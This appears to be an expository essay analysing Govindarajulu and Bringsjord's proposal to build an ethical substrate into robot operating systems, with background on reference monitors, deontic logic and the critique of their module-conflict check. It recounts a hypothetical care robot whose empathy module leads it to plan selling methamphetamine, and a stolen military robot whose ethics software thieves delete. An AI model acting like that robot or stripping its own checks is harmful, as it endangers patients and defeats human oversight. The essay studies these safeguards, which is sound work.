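# Embedding Ethical Reasoning in a Robot's Operating System

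## Operating systems, reference monitors and the language of obligation

An ethical substrate is a proposed layer of robot software that must approve every action the robot takes, and every change to its programs, beforehand. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), both of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued that every robot operating system should include one. They placed the layer between the robot's sensors and actuators (motors, grippers and other moving parts) and all of its higher-level software. They called this demand the Ethical Substrate Requirement. They reasoned that anyone who can replace an application can also remove the ethical checks inside it.

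The proposal combines two older bodies of work. Since the early 1970s, computer security researchers have studied how to build a check that no program can bypass. Deontic logic, a branch of philosophical logic, provides a notation for what an agent must do, must not do, and may either do or not do.

### Kernels, applications and privilege

An operating system is the software that runs a computer's hardware and shares it among programs. Its most privileged part is the kernel. Applications, such as a web browser or a robot's route planner, run above the kernel and have fewer rights. The processor enforces this difference. In its privileged mode, it can execute every instruction, including those that control devices and assign memory. If a program tries to use one of those instructions in unprivileged mode, the instruction fails and the processor passes control to the kernel.

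Suppose an application on a wheeled robot needs to set a speed by sending the number 40 to the motor controller, a small circuit board at the end of a cable. The application cannot put the number on the cable itself. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The processor switches to privileged mode and starts running kernel code at an entry point that the application did not choose. The kernel checks whether the user the application is running for has permission to write to that device. If so, a device driver inside the kernel sends the number down the cable. If not, the kernel returns an error code to the application and does not send the number. On Linux and other relatives of UNIX, the kernel normally makes this check once, when the application first opens the device, and does not repeat it for later writes.

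The check determines only who may write to which device, not whether 40 is a safe speed when a patient is standing in the doorway.

### The layers of a robot's software

A robot that carries medicines around a hospital might use a laser scanner to measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. A driver program turns the readings into messages. A second program compares those messages with a floor plan to estimate where the robot is. A planner uses the estimate and the destination to compute a route. A controller converts the route into wheel speeds many times a second, and another driver passes the speeds to the motors.

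Engineers usually write these as separate programs and connect them with middleware, software that carries messages between a robot's programs. The usual example is ROS, the Robot Operating System. A program in ROS publishes messages under a named topic, and every program subscribed to that topic receives them, so a developer can replace one planner with another without changing the other programs. ROS is a collection of ordinary programs and libraries that runs above a kernel, most often Linux, and despite its name it is not an operating system in the sense of the previous paragraphs. It has only the privileges the kernel grants it. The kernel treats the robot's software as a group of programs exchanging data, one or two of which write to a motor controller.

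"Operating system" can therefore mean two layers in this debate, and the 2015 chapter points to both. It opens with a story, set in 2084, about hospital robots that run a system named Robotic Substrate. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe this system as a descendant of early UNIX, which has a kernel, and in a footnote they liken it to ROS, which runs above one. The difference matters because a program in the middleware could examine the meaning of a message such as "take this drug to bed 12", but by the time the instruction reaches the kernel it has become a stream of wheel speeds.

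### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, gives the standard account of a check that programs cannot bypass. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share the same computers. Until then, its main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel considered a harder case, a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write and run programs. Guards and locked doors cannot stop such a user, so the system has to control what each running program can reach.

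The panel recommended what it called a reference monitor. The panel's design divides the contents of a computer into subjects, which are users and the programs acting for them, and objects, which include files, memory, other programs and peripheral devices. A table with a row for each subject and a column for each object lists what each subject may do to each object, such as read, write to or execute it. Whenever a program tries to access an object, the monitor checks the attempt against the table.

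Anderson set three requirements for a mechanism of this kind:

- Every access must go through it. Security engineers call this property complete mediation.
- No program may be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Complete mediation implies that any programs designers exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must be tamperproof and verifiable too. Anderson argued that the mechanism must be small so that it can be certified, because there is no basis for declaring the system secure if nobody can establish that the mechanism works in all cases.

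The report describes a commercial system, the Honeywell 635 computer, that failed every requirement for a reference monitor. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which amounted to a simple reference monitor. To perform input or output, however, the program had to call the supervisor of the operating system, GCOS III, and most of GCOS III ran with the register's check switched off. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since testers had already broken into it in a number of exercises. Anderson added that a similar criticism applied to all other commercial systems of the day. The case applies quite directly to robots, because a command to a motor is an output operation, and the Honeywell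 check lapsed during output.

Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor concept assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that somebody protects the equipment and its communication lines, and that the hardware works. Physical protection is a large assumption for a robot, which often works within reach of strangers.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not cite Anderson. They say they were inspired partly by the "somewhat shallow security mechanisms" of present operating systems, and more directly by the recent success in formally verifying kernels. Even so, they share his concern with complete mediation, since they require every action to pass through the substrate, and with tampering, since they worry about thieves who discard a robot's ethical software. The main difference is that Anderson's monitor consults a table filled in beforehand, while an ethical substrate has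 to reason about the situation at hand, and software that can do so is unlikely to be small.

### The trusted computing base

Security seldom depends on the reference monitor alone. Rushby (1981) explained in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* that designers build a security kernel, the software at the core of a reference monitor, to gather all security-critical software in one place. Once they have proved the kernel secure, the rest of the software should no longer matter to security. In practice, however, some programs outside the kernel need exemptions from its rules.

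Rushby's example is a print spooler, the program that queues documents for a printer. On a military system, the spooler has to run at the highest classification to read everybody's documents. But the kernel's rules prevent a highly classified program from altering files at lower levels, because the changes could carry secrets downwards. Deleting a file counts as altering it, so the spooler can print a low-level document but cannot delete it afterwards. Designers solve the problem by making the spooler a trusted process, with permission to break the rule. The security of the system then depends on the spooler as well as the kernel.

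Rushby used the term trusted computing base for the kernel and its trusted processes, all of which somebody has to verify. Engineers now use it more broadly, for everything in a system that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold, including hardware, so what belongs to the base depends on the guarantee. If a manufacturer promises that a hospital robot will never enter the operating theatre, the base includes the laser scanner, the floor plan and the program that estimates the robot's position, because even a perfect monitor will approve the wrong movement if that estimate is wrong.

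### Obligatory, impermissible, optional

A table of permissions can record that a program may write to a motor, but not that a robot ought to fetch help when a patient falls. The Rensselaer group uses deontic logic to express such obligations. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain their proposal with the simplest version, standard deontic logic, which they call problematic but adequate as a first approximation.

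The starting point is ordinary propositional logic, in which letters such as *p* stand for statements and symbols join them: ¬*p* means "not *p*", and *p* ∧ *q* means "*p* and *q*". Deontic logic adds the operator Ob. The formula Ob(*p*) reads "*p* is obligatory". The statement *p* may describe a state of the world or an action. Two further operators are abbreviations:

Im(*p*) = Ob(¬*p*)

Op(*p*) = ¬Ob(*p*) ∧ ¬Im(*p*)

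Driving offers an example of each. If *p* is "the driver stops at the red light", then Ob(*p*) holds. If *p* is "the driver takes the wheel drunk", then Im(*p*) holds, because the act is impermissible, meaning the driver has an obligation not to do it. If *p* is "the driver listens to the radio", then Op(*p*) holds, because the driver has no obligation either way. Standard deontic logic does not allow anything to be both obligatory and impermissible, so within a consistent code every statement falls into exactly one of the three classes.

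"Optional" is narrower here than "permissible". An action is permissible whenever it is not impermissible, so stopping at the red light, which is obligatory, is also permissible but not optional. A robot that takes only permissible actions may therefore still neglect its duties, for example by standing idle while a patient calls for help.

The simple notation Ob(*p*) also does not record who has the obligation, when they have it, or what they know and intend. It therefore cannot distinguish a nurse who gives the wrong drug by mistake from one who does so deliberately. The Rensselaer group has a richer logic for such distinctions, the deontic cognitive event calculus, which represents time, belief, knowledge and intention as well as obligation. For instance, **K**(*a*, *t*, φ) means that agent *a* knows at time *t* that φ is true.

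### History of the proposal

The group first asked what to check before a robot acts. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that robots, such as those in hospitals and on battlefields, should perform an action only if there is a proof that it is permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected. They also wanted robots to carry out their obligations, as far as ties and conflicts between available actions allow. Their worked example is a robot in an intensive care unit that can end a patient's life.

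The idea of an unremovable base appeared eight years later. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014) asked whether a badly engineered robot could suffer from akrasia, the philosophers' term for acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do. They modelled a robot as a "robotic substrate" on which engineers install modules, pieces of software that they can add or remove. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) reproduce the definition in a set of lecture slides, *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*. It compares the substrate to an operating system and describes it as a part of the robot that nobody can remove or modify. The modules may use neural networks or any other method internally.

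The 2015 chapter, in Robert Trappl's collection *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems*, kept the robotic substrate and put the ethical substrate into its architecture. It was a position paper about a system that did not yet exist. The group was then developing a set of ethical reasoners that the DIARC robot platform could consult when a situation seemed ethically charged, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote that this arrangement failed their requirement. They had no operating-system-level access to healthcare or military robots. Another chapter, "Ethical Operating Systems", followed in 2018. According to the publication list of the RAIR Lab, the group's laboratory at Rensselaer, its authors were Govindarajulu, Bringsjord, Atriya Sen, Jean-Claude Paquin and Kevin O'Neill.

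Two papers restated the proposal in 2021. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, published in February, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) imagined guns with an ethical reasoner that locks them against a murderer. They answered the objection that hackers could discard the reasoner by saying that their approach brings machine ethics down to "an immutable hardware level", but conceded that the difficulty needs a longer discussion. This moved the proposed check down again, since hardware lies beneath an operating system of either kind.

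Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, set out four steps towards a moral machine: choose an ethical theory, automate the proofs about what it allows, build that reasoning into the robot's operating system, and install the result in a physical robot. They wrote that safeguards above the operating system are faster to engineer, but that only a substrate within it guarantees that the chosen ethics stay in force. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu co-wrote, repeats the four steps for artificial agents in general. In the same paper, Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, accepts that some environments call for rigorous ethical reasoning behind every decision,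 but argues that other systems may need only a governor module with transparent rules.

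## The argument for putting ethical checks beneath the applications

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make their case with two stories, a long one about a hospital robot and a short one about a stolen military robot.

In the long story, the world's welfare and medical systems collapse in the early 2040s, and healthcare comes to depend on cheap, tireless robots. The collapse also ends the use of the expensive deontic-logic software that had regulated their behavior. By 2084, a company named Illium Health uses a class of humanoid robots to care for terminally ill patients. An internal study finds that the robots' lack of empathy is shortening these patients' lives and hurting profits, so Illium buys COLT, a "deep-empathy" module, from a start-up known for simulating emotions. The chief robotics officer judges that COLT poses no ethical or physical risk and quickly approves it.

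One of the robots then cares for a historian in his forties who has leukaemia and at best three months to live. The robot has information that his six-year-old daughter will almost certainly end up on the streets after he dies. Among his things it finds a recording of a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with terminal cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT rates this as the correct action and instructs the robot to do the same. The buyers would be recovering addicts in Illium's care. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add in a footnote that the robot could instead invent an equally addictive drug that no law yet covers, which would get past any check that looked only for crimes.

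In the short story, NATO has fitted all its military robots with excellent ethical control software, but the software runs above the operating system. A well-funded terrorist organisation steals one of the robots, deletes the software and uses the robot for its own purposes.

### Future 1 and Future 2

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the stories to contrast two futures. In Future 1, the operating system has only shallow rules against obvious and immediate harm, such as firing a loaded gun at a person. The drug-selling plan passes these rules, and the stolen robot has no other ethical controls. In Future 2, the operating system contains an ethical substrate that must approve any action the robot plans, including actions that might follow from installing a new module. The robot does not depend on COLT's makers for general ethical judgement, which they had neither the expertise nor a business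 reason to build into their product. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that the terrorists' trivial re-engineering is "simply not possible" in Future 2.

The Ethical Substrate Requirement calls for Future 2, whether or not designers have also built ethical controls into the robot's higher-level software. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that the requirement could have a series of increasingly strict versions, but they do not list them.

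They are also not quite consistent about how much the requirement covers. At first they say that the substrate should ideally approve software changes as well as vet plans and actions. Later they treat this approval as part of the requirement, and they give its absence as one of two reasons their reasoners for the DIARC platform fell short.

### Unvetted modules and thieves

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not set out their argument as a list of premises. A reconstruction might run as follows:

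1. Companies will add modules to robots whose authors had neither the expertise nor a business reason to build in ethical reasoning.
2. A module that looks harmless by itself can lead a robot to do wrong once it runs alongside the robot's other modules and knowledge.
3. A check inside the operating system can examine every planned action and every new module in the light of everything the robot knows, and so catch such combinations.
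4. Some people who get hold of a robot will want to use it without its ethical checks.
5. Anyone who can replace the software above the operating system can delete the checks located there, and the robot will still work.
6. Nobody can delete a check inside the operating system so easily.
7. Therefore, ethical checks that are to withstand both unvetted modules and hostile users must sit inside the operating system.

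Premises 1 to 3 are enough for the hospital case. COLT's makers are honest, and the chief robotics officer reviewed their product, but only by itself. The trouble arises when the robot has a duty to look after the patient's needs, has information that he needs money, and has no legal way to earn it. To catch this combination, a checker has to examine all the modules together. It does not have to resist attack, because nobody is attacking it. It could also be in the middleware instead of the operating system, as long as no module can reach the motors by another route.

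Premises 4 to 6 support the military case, where a view across all the modules doesn't help because the thief simply wants the checks gone and doesn't care whether the modules fit together ethically. Whether a check is useful here depends on whether it survives the theft, however crude or refined its moral reasoning. The checks therefore need to be protected from whoever has the robot.

Premise 6 is the weakest of the six. A thief with the robot on a workbench may be able to replace the whole operating system, including the ethical substrate, and the 2015 chapter does not describe anything that would prevent this. Anderson's panel could assume that somebody was guarding the computer, but here the attacker has it. The group's later answer was to take machine ethics down to the hardware. In their paper on mass shootings, Bringsjord and colleagues cite the 2015 chapter for this idea, although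 it argues only for the operating-system level, along with the 2018 chapter "Ethical Operating Systems". The 2018 chapter, published in *Reflections on Programming Systems*, edited by Liesbeth De Mol and Giuseppe Primiero, is the group's longest statement of the proposal, at 26 pages against 15 for the original, according to the RAIR Lab publication list. By citing it for the move to hardware, the group uses it to support the argument about thieves and hackers rather than the argument about unvetted modules.

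Illium's robots had lost their original safeguards years earlier because the safeguards were expensive, not because of a careless supplier or a thief. A company that sells robot operating systems could drop the ethical substrate from its next release for the same reason. Placing the substrate deep in the software would not prevent this, but a law might. In their 2023 paper with Nallur and colleagues, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu wrote that, given enough money and talent, they saw no reason why governments should not require such systems of AI companies that transport goods and people.

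### The speed limiter

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a removable safeguard is worth little, comparing it with the speed limiters in many cars. Many owners can easily disable the limiter with instructions from the internet, and the car still drives perfectly well. Even a limiter that infallibly protected passengers below a certain speed would have limited value if it were this easy to disable. People also have far more to gain from removing the ethical controls from a military robot than from driving very fast.

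The comparison supports the point about thieves and owners but has no bearing on unvetted modules. It also shows that depth is not quite the right measure, since the limiter in a modern car usually runs in the engine control unit, well below anything the driver normally touches, and enthusiasts still reprogram it. A limiter that nobody could remove without ruining the car would be a better deterrent, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord come close to making this point when they stress that the car remains drivable.

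They could not build the alternative themselves. They admitted that without operating-system-level access to such robots, they could work only on high-level modules that hospital IT staff or enemy hackers could disable. However good such modules become, they "will have little power if they are simply disengaged".

### Is the operating system the only place?

Bringsjord and colleagues made their strongest claim for the operating system in 2021, as part of their four-step method for building a moral machine. The first step is to choose an ethical theory. They accept any theory, including utilitarianism, virtue ethics and divine command, as long as one can state formally what it makes obligatory, permissible and forbidden. The second step is to prove which behaviour is ethical, and for this they use an automated theorem prover named ShadowProver.

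They make the claim about the operating system in the third step, where they compare the substrate with quicker safeguards above the operating system. Those safeguards restrict only "obviously" dangerous capabilities, so the robot could still behave unethically in unforeseen ways. They write that only the substrate offers "any guarantee" that the chosen theory and code will remain in force. Within three sentences, they move from unforeseen behaviour, the problem with COLT, to whether the rules stay in place, the problem with the thief. In the 2023 version, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu name cybercriminals as an example of a threat the guarantee should withstand.

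The two options differ in how much the check covers as well as in where it sits. If one separates these, there are four possibilities, and the group's own examples illustrate all of them:

| | Above the operating system | Inside the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| **Check for obvious dangers only** | The quick option of 2021 | The shallow rules of Future 1 |
| **Full ethical reasoning** | The NATO robot before the theft | The ethical substrate |

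The 2021 comparison is between the quick option and the ethical substrate, which differ in more than location, so it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from location. Full ethical reasoning above the operating system could work just as well against an unvetted module. It fails against a thief, whereas a shallow rule inside the operating system might still stop the stolen robot from shooting somebody.

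Other researchers have kept ethical checks separate from the rest of the robot without building them into the operating system. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning is generally credited to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed an "ethical governor" for the targeting systems of autonomous weapons. Arkin later adapted the design to healthcare, where the governor monitors conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver, and selects a remark or gesture when it should intervene.

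*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) goes further by dividing an AI agent into three parts. A Moral Module works out which types of action are permissible. A Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, picks the most useful action among those. A Guard makes sure that the agent carries out only permissible actions. The design is meant for nearly any kind of agent, and the paper's example is a language model acting as a therapist, which has to weigh confidentiality against the risk that a patient will harm himself. Jahn and colleagues aim for formal verification and statistical guarantees, and the three-part division does not require an operating system. This counts against the word "only" for unvetted modules, but it does not settle the matter of thieves, because the Guard is meant to contain the agent and not its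 owner.

*Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* offers an alternative for dealing with thieves, which is to treat ethics modules like device drivers. A robot that carries a gun, gives tax advice and drives on roads would need valid ethics modules for gun law, the tax code and traffic rules before it could be fully operational. Anyone who deleted the gun-law module would lose the use of the gun, whereas disabling a speed limiter causes no such loss. This protection comes from making the robot's abilities depend on the ethics modules rather than from placing the modules beneath the applications. A skilled thief might also be able to remove the dependency.

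So the "only" holds at most against people who can replace everything above the operating system but nothing inside it. Covering them is still useful, and they probably include many hospital IT departments.

The guarantee also doesn't cover machines that have no substrate. Bringsjord and colleagues address this objection in the paper on mass shootings, using the rifles from the *Charlie Hebdo* attack in Paris as an example. People had bought the rifles legally in Slovakia, modified them and smuggled them into France. "Outlaw" manufacturers could likewise sell weapons without any ethical AI. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that ethical AI elsewhere in a city full of sensors could notice the attackers on their way and stop them. That may be so, but the protection would then come from surveillance rather than a substrate in the weapon. In 2023 Bringsjord and Govindarajulu conceded a similar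 limit to the four steps in general, which is that more powerful or more intelligent unethical machines could easily overcome the resulting robots.

### Ethical reasoning in the robot's own deliberation

The main rival view comes from a collaborator, Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, he argues that moral capabilities should be "deeply integrated" into the robot's control architecture. The Rensselaer group was extending his laboratory's architecture, DIARC.

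Scheutz argues that ethical checks added to a robot's existing rules soon prove inadequate. Suppose a robot has a rule to perform an action in a situation where that action is wrong. The designers can give it a list of impermissible actions to consult first. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong, so they add inaction to the list and have the robot choose the best remaining action. In some situations, no permissible action remains. The designers could then have the robot choose the action with the highest utility, but that may not be the least harmful one, because ordinary utility calculations leave out moral harm.

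Scheutz gives the example of a care robot whose patient wakes up in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The drug would do no harm, but the robot has a duty to consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication, and the wireless connection is down. It can either break that duty or let the patient suffer needlessly. If the rules forbid both, a layer that can only approve or reject actions cannot help the robot choose. Scheutz believes such cases call for a robot that weighs norms and values as it decides, roughly as people do, and that people in these situations also rely on being able to justify a broken rule afterwards. In *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, Scheutz (2017) added that no existing cognitive architecture had even rudimentary moral competence.

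Jahn and colleagues, by contrast, oppose integration because when a single decision function handles both an agent's goals and its moral limits, engineers cannot test the limits separately and the people affected cannot easily contest a decision. However, their Moral Module partly answers Scheutz's complaint, since it supplies the permissible types of action before the agent chooses, rather than only vetoing choices.

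The "whether or not" clause of the Ethical Substrate Requirement is a reply to Scheutz. Even a robot with good moral judgement of its own needs the substrate, because that judgement is software above the operating system, where a new module can disrupt it and a thief can delete it. The robot can still deliberate as Scheutz wishes, and the substrate can check the outcome. Scheutz's own work also provides a reason to check everything. He leaves open how a robot can detect that a situation is morally charged, which may not be obvious at first, as when COLT's plan began as an attempt to look after a patient. A robot that consults its ethical reasoner only in morally charged situations will go wrong whenever it fails to detect one.

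Two systems for moral reasoning in one robot can disagree. If the care robot's deliberation favours giving the painkiller but the substrate enforces the duty to consult, the substrate overrides the deliberation, because no command reaches the robot's arm without the substrate's approval. Giving the painkiller may still have been the better choice for the patient in pain.

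## How the ethical substrate checks modules for conflicts

To block a dangerous module, an ethical substrate needs a description of what the module will lead the robot to do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose that every module come with such a description, written in logical formulas. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then looks for contradictions among the descriptions. The two researchers express the idea in standard deontic logic and try it on a shortened version of the drug-selling story.

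### Module declarations

The declaration of a module M has four parts, ⟨M_OB, M_OP, M_IM, KB_M⟩. The first three list what M treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden. The last is a knowledge base of statements about what M can do and what information it holds. For example, a module that delivers medicines might list arriving on time as obligatory, using the lift as optional and leaving drugs unattended as forbidden. Its knowledge base might record that the tray holds six bottles.

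Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would accept any module that has a declaration, even one that throws darts at a wall. The supplier can write the declaration, or a program can construct it from the module. An earlier paper on akratic robots, which Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce, had already paired each module with a knowledge base. The 2015 chapter added the three lists.

The robot has its own knowledge base, KB_Robot, which describes the outside world. In Future 2 it also has the lists R_OB, R_OP and R_IM, which belong to the robot rather than to any module.

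### The local check and the global check

Both checks combine statements and test whether they lead to a contradiction. In the notation, ∪ joins sets, ⇒ means "if … then", ⊥ stands for a contradiction, and ⊢ means that the statements on its left prove the one on its right.

The local check, which belongs to Future 1, takes one module at a time:

KB_Robot ∪ KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM ⊢ ⊥

A module fails if the prover proves a contradiction. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that this is precisely the approach of the group's 2006 paper, but that approach required a proof of permissibility, so a robot with too little information would do nothing. The local check passes a module whenever the prover finds no contradiction, so too little information makes a module more likely to pass.

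The global check, which belongs to Future 2, pools the declarations of all the modules (M, N and so on) with the robot's own ethical rules:

KB_Robot ∪ R_OB ∪ R_OP ∪ R_IM ∪ KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM ∪ KB_N ∪ N_OB ∪ N_OP ∪ N_IM ∪ … ⊢ ⊥

The global check includes every premise used in the local checks, so it finds every conflict they find, and possibly more. But it compares declarations, and the 2015 chapter has no separate formula for checking a single planned action, although the substrate must approve each one. One could add the planned action to the global check's premises and run the same test.

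### The drug-selling example

The robot in the example looks after a poor patient. The GEN module gathers information and turns it into statements about the world. COLT, the empathy module, requires the robot to take care of the patient's needs. The symbol ∨ means "or".

| Premise | Where it comes from | Local check on COLT | Local check on GEN | Global check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ob(take-care-of-needs) | COLT | yes | no | yes |
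| needs-money | GEN | no | yes | yes |
| ¬other-legal-activity | GEN | no | yes | yes |
| take-care-of-needs | KB_Robot | yes | yes | yes |
| (take-care-of-needs ∧ needs-money) ⇒ give-money | KB_Robot | yes | yes | yes |
| give-money ⇒ have-money | KB_Robot | yes | yes | yes |
| have-money ⇒ (sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity) | KB_Robot | yes | yes | yes |
| sell-drug ⇒ illegal-act | KB_Robot | yes | yes | yes |
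| illegal-act is forbidden | the robot's own rules | no | no | yes |

From the pooled premises, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. take-care-of-needs (KB_Robot)
2. needs-money (GEN)
3. give-money (from 1 and 2)
4. have-money (from 3)
5. sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity (from 4)
6. ¬other-legal-activity (GEN)
7. sell-drug (from 5 and 6)
8. illegal-act (from 7)

The last line contradicts the ban on illegal acts, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that a standard theorem prover detects the inconsistency. Both modules pass their local checks. The check on COLT stops at line 1 because it doesn't include the facts that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any. The check on GEN lacks only the ban, so it finds no conflict.

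This last point weakens the demonstration a little. KB_Robot already contains take-care-of-needs as a plain fact, so GEN and KB_Robot are enough to reach line 8 without COLT, and uninstalling COLT would leave the contradiction in place. If the designers added the ban to the local checks, GEN would fail on its own, with no need to combine modules.

The example is easily fixed by removing the plain fact from KB_Robot and deriving line 1 from COLT's duty. GEN then gives the robot no reason to act, and COLT gives it no reason to find money. Both modules pass their local checks even with the ban included, and the drug sale follows only from their combined premises. This is surely the case Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had in mind, since in their story the trouble starts when Illium installs COLT. But the fixed example requires inferring "the robot takes care of the patient's needs" from "the robot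 ought to take care of the patient's needs", which standard deontic logic does not allow.

### What follows from an obligation

Standard deontic logic adds three principles to propositional logic. They stand as follows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), with the symbols adapted:

- Ob(*p* ⇒ *q*) ⇒ (Ob(*p*) ⇒ Ob(*q*)). If a conditional is obligatory and its first half is obligatory, so is its second half.
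- Ob(*p*) ⇒ ¬Ob(¬*p*). Nothing is obligatory if its negation is.
- If *p* is a theorem, so is Ob(*p*). A theorem is a statement that the logic proves without any premises about the world.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord quote the second principle correctly but wrongly explain it as meaning that if something is obligatory, its negation is optional. The principle means only that the negation is not obligatory. The negation of an obligatory act is in fact forbidden. For example, if a nurse must wash her hands, she may not leave them unwashed.

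They also quote a rule that follows from the other two principles. If *p* ⇒ *q* is a theorem, then Ob(*p*) ⇒ Ob(*q*) is a theorem too. The third principle gives Ob(*p* ⇒ *q*), and the first then gives Ob(*p*) ⇒ Ob(*q*). They explain the rule as saying that if *p* "causes" *q*, then *q* is obligatory whenever *p* is. This reading is too broad, because causes and effects are facts about the world, and the rule covers only connections that hold by logic alone, such as that between "the robot brings water and a blanket" and "the robot brings water".

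None of the conditionals in the drug-selling example is a theorem. Logic alone does not make it true that looking after a poor man means giving him money, or that selling a drug is illegal. Ob(give-money) therefore does not follow from COLT's duty.

A prohibition has a similar limit, because it is an obligation not to do something, and an obligation can go unfulfilled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that impermissible things do happen. If a robot commits an illegal act, it has violated the ban, but "this is forbidden" and "this happened" are still consistent, as they must be for the logic to be useful to a court.

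The printed premises are consistent because there is a situation in which they are all true. Logicians describe such situations with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Ob(*p*) is true if *p* holds in every acceptable world, and there has to be at least one. We can take the actual world to be the one in the derivation, where the patient is poor and the robot sells drugs, and assume a single acceptable world, where the patient has his own money, the robot takes care of his needs, and nobody breaks the law. COLT's duty and the ban are then both true, because in the acceptable world the robot takes care of the patient and no illegal act occurs. All the plain facts and conditionals are true in the actual world. A prover that follows the rules of standard deontic logic will therefore find no contradiction, and the global check will approve COLT.

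The gap also affects the local check. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord first write this check as a test of whether the premises prove *s* ⇒ Ob(*p*), where *s* is an action the module requires and *p* is one it forbids. They call this equivalent to looking for a contradiction, but Ob(*s*), Im(*p*) and *s* ⇒ Ob(*p*) together imply only that the robot does not do *s*. The robot has then neglected a duty, which is again a violation and not a contradiction. The two tests coincide if one adds *s* as a premise, which means assuming that the robot does what the module requires.

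### Encodings that make the proof succeed

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord print a proof of inconsistency that they obtained with the theorem prover SNARK, and they published the example's source code on GitHub as EthicalSubstrate. SNARK works in first-order logic, which can express "all" and "some" but has no operator for obligation. Anyone who uses it for deontic reasoning therefore has to choose a way to encode obligation, and at least three encodings would produce the contradiction.

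The simplest encoding drops the operators. A duty Ob(*p*) becomes *p*, and a ban Im(*p*) becomes ¬*p*. Line 8 is then illegal-act, which contradicts the ban ¬illegal-act and completes the proof. The printed premises fit this encoding best. KB_Robot lists take-care-of-needs without an operator, and the forbidden list contains a bare illegal-act, which has to mean ¬illegal-act because otherwise nothing would contradict line 8.

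This encoding tests whether the robot can obey all its rules at once, given the facts, which may be the most useful thing to know for somebody about to install a module. But it also prevents the robot from representing a broken rule. Suppose the robot has already sold the drug and records this in its knowledge base. The premises are now contradictory whatever the modules contain, so every new module fails the check, including one that would tell a doctor what has happened.

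Dropping the operators also leaves the optional list out of the check. If COLT's declaration described selling drugs as optional, no premise would force the robot to sell any, and COLT would pass. However, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say the global check tests "at least" whether an obligatory action could lead to a forbidden one, which allows for a stricter test.

The group's richer logic partly leads to the same encoding. In the version of the deontic cognitive event calculus that Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce, an agent that has an obligation and believes it does knows that it intends the act. Under further rules, an agent that intends an act perceives that it happens, what an agent perceives it also knows, and what it knows is true. A robot that reasons by these rules therefore does whatever it correctly believes it is obliged to do, and COLT's obligation would become the plain fact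 that KB_Robot already contains.

The second encoding keeps the operators and puts the facts inside them. If the premises include Ob(needs-money), Ob(¬other-legal-activity), and each conditional in the same form, such as Ob(sell-drug ⇒ illegal-act), then Ob(illegal-act) follows from COLT's duty by the first principle of standard deontic logic. This contradicts the ban by the second principle.

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, applied this technique to an example from the group's 2006 paper. One hospital robot can end a patient's life support, and another can delay pain medication. The strictest of four ethical codes forbids both acts, and a separate rule rates the outcome as best if neither occurs. Furbach and colleagues repeated the rating rules inside the operator so that they hold in every acceptable world. The prover then showed that only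 the strictest code guarantees the best outcome. The proof took about 2.6 seconds with their own prover, Hyper, and slightly less with another. That delay hardly matters when installing a module, but it would be far too long before each wheel command.

This encoding does little harm for general rules. An acceptable world in which selling the drug is illegal is just a world with the same law as ours. The encoding causes trouble for particular misfortunes, because Ob(needs-money) means that the patient ought to need money. Philosophers call this difficulty the Good Samaritan paradox, in which the duty to help an injured man seems to imply that there ought to be an injured man. If the hospital installed a module that applies for welfare payments and makes it obligatory that the patient not be in need, the module's declaration would contain Ob(¬needs-money). This contradicts Ob(needs-money),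 so the substrate would reject the only module that could have helped the patient lawfully.

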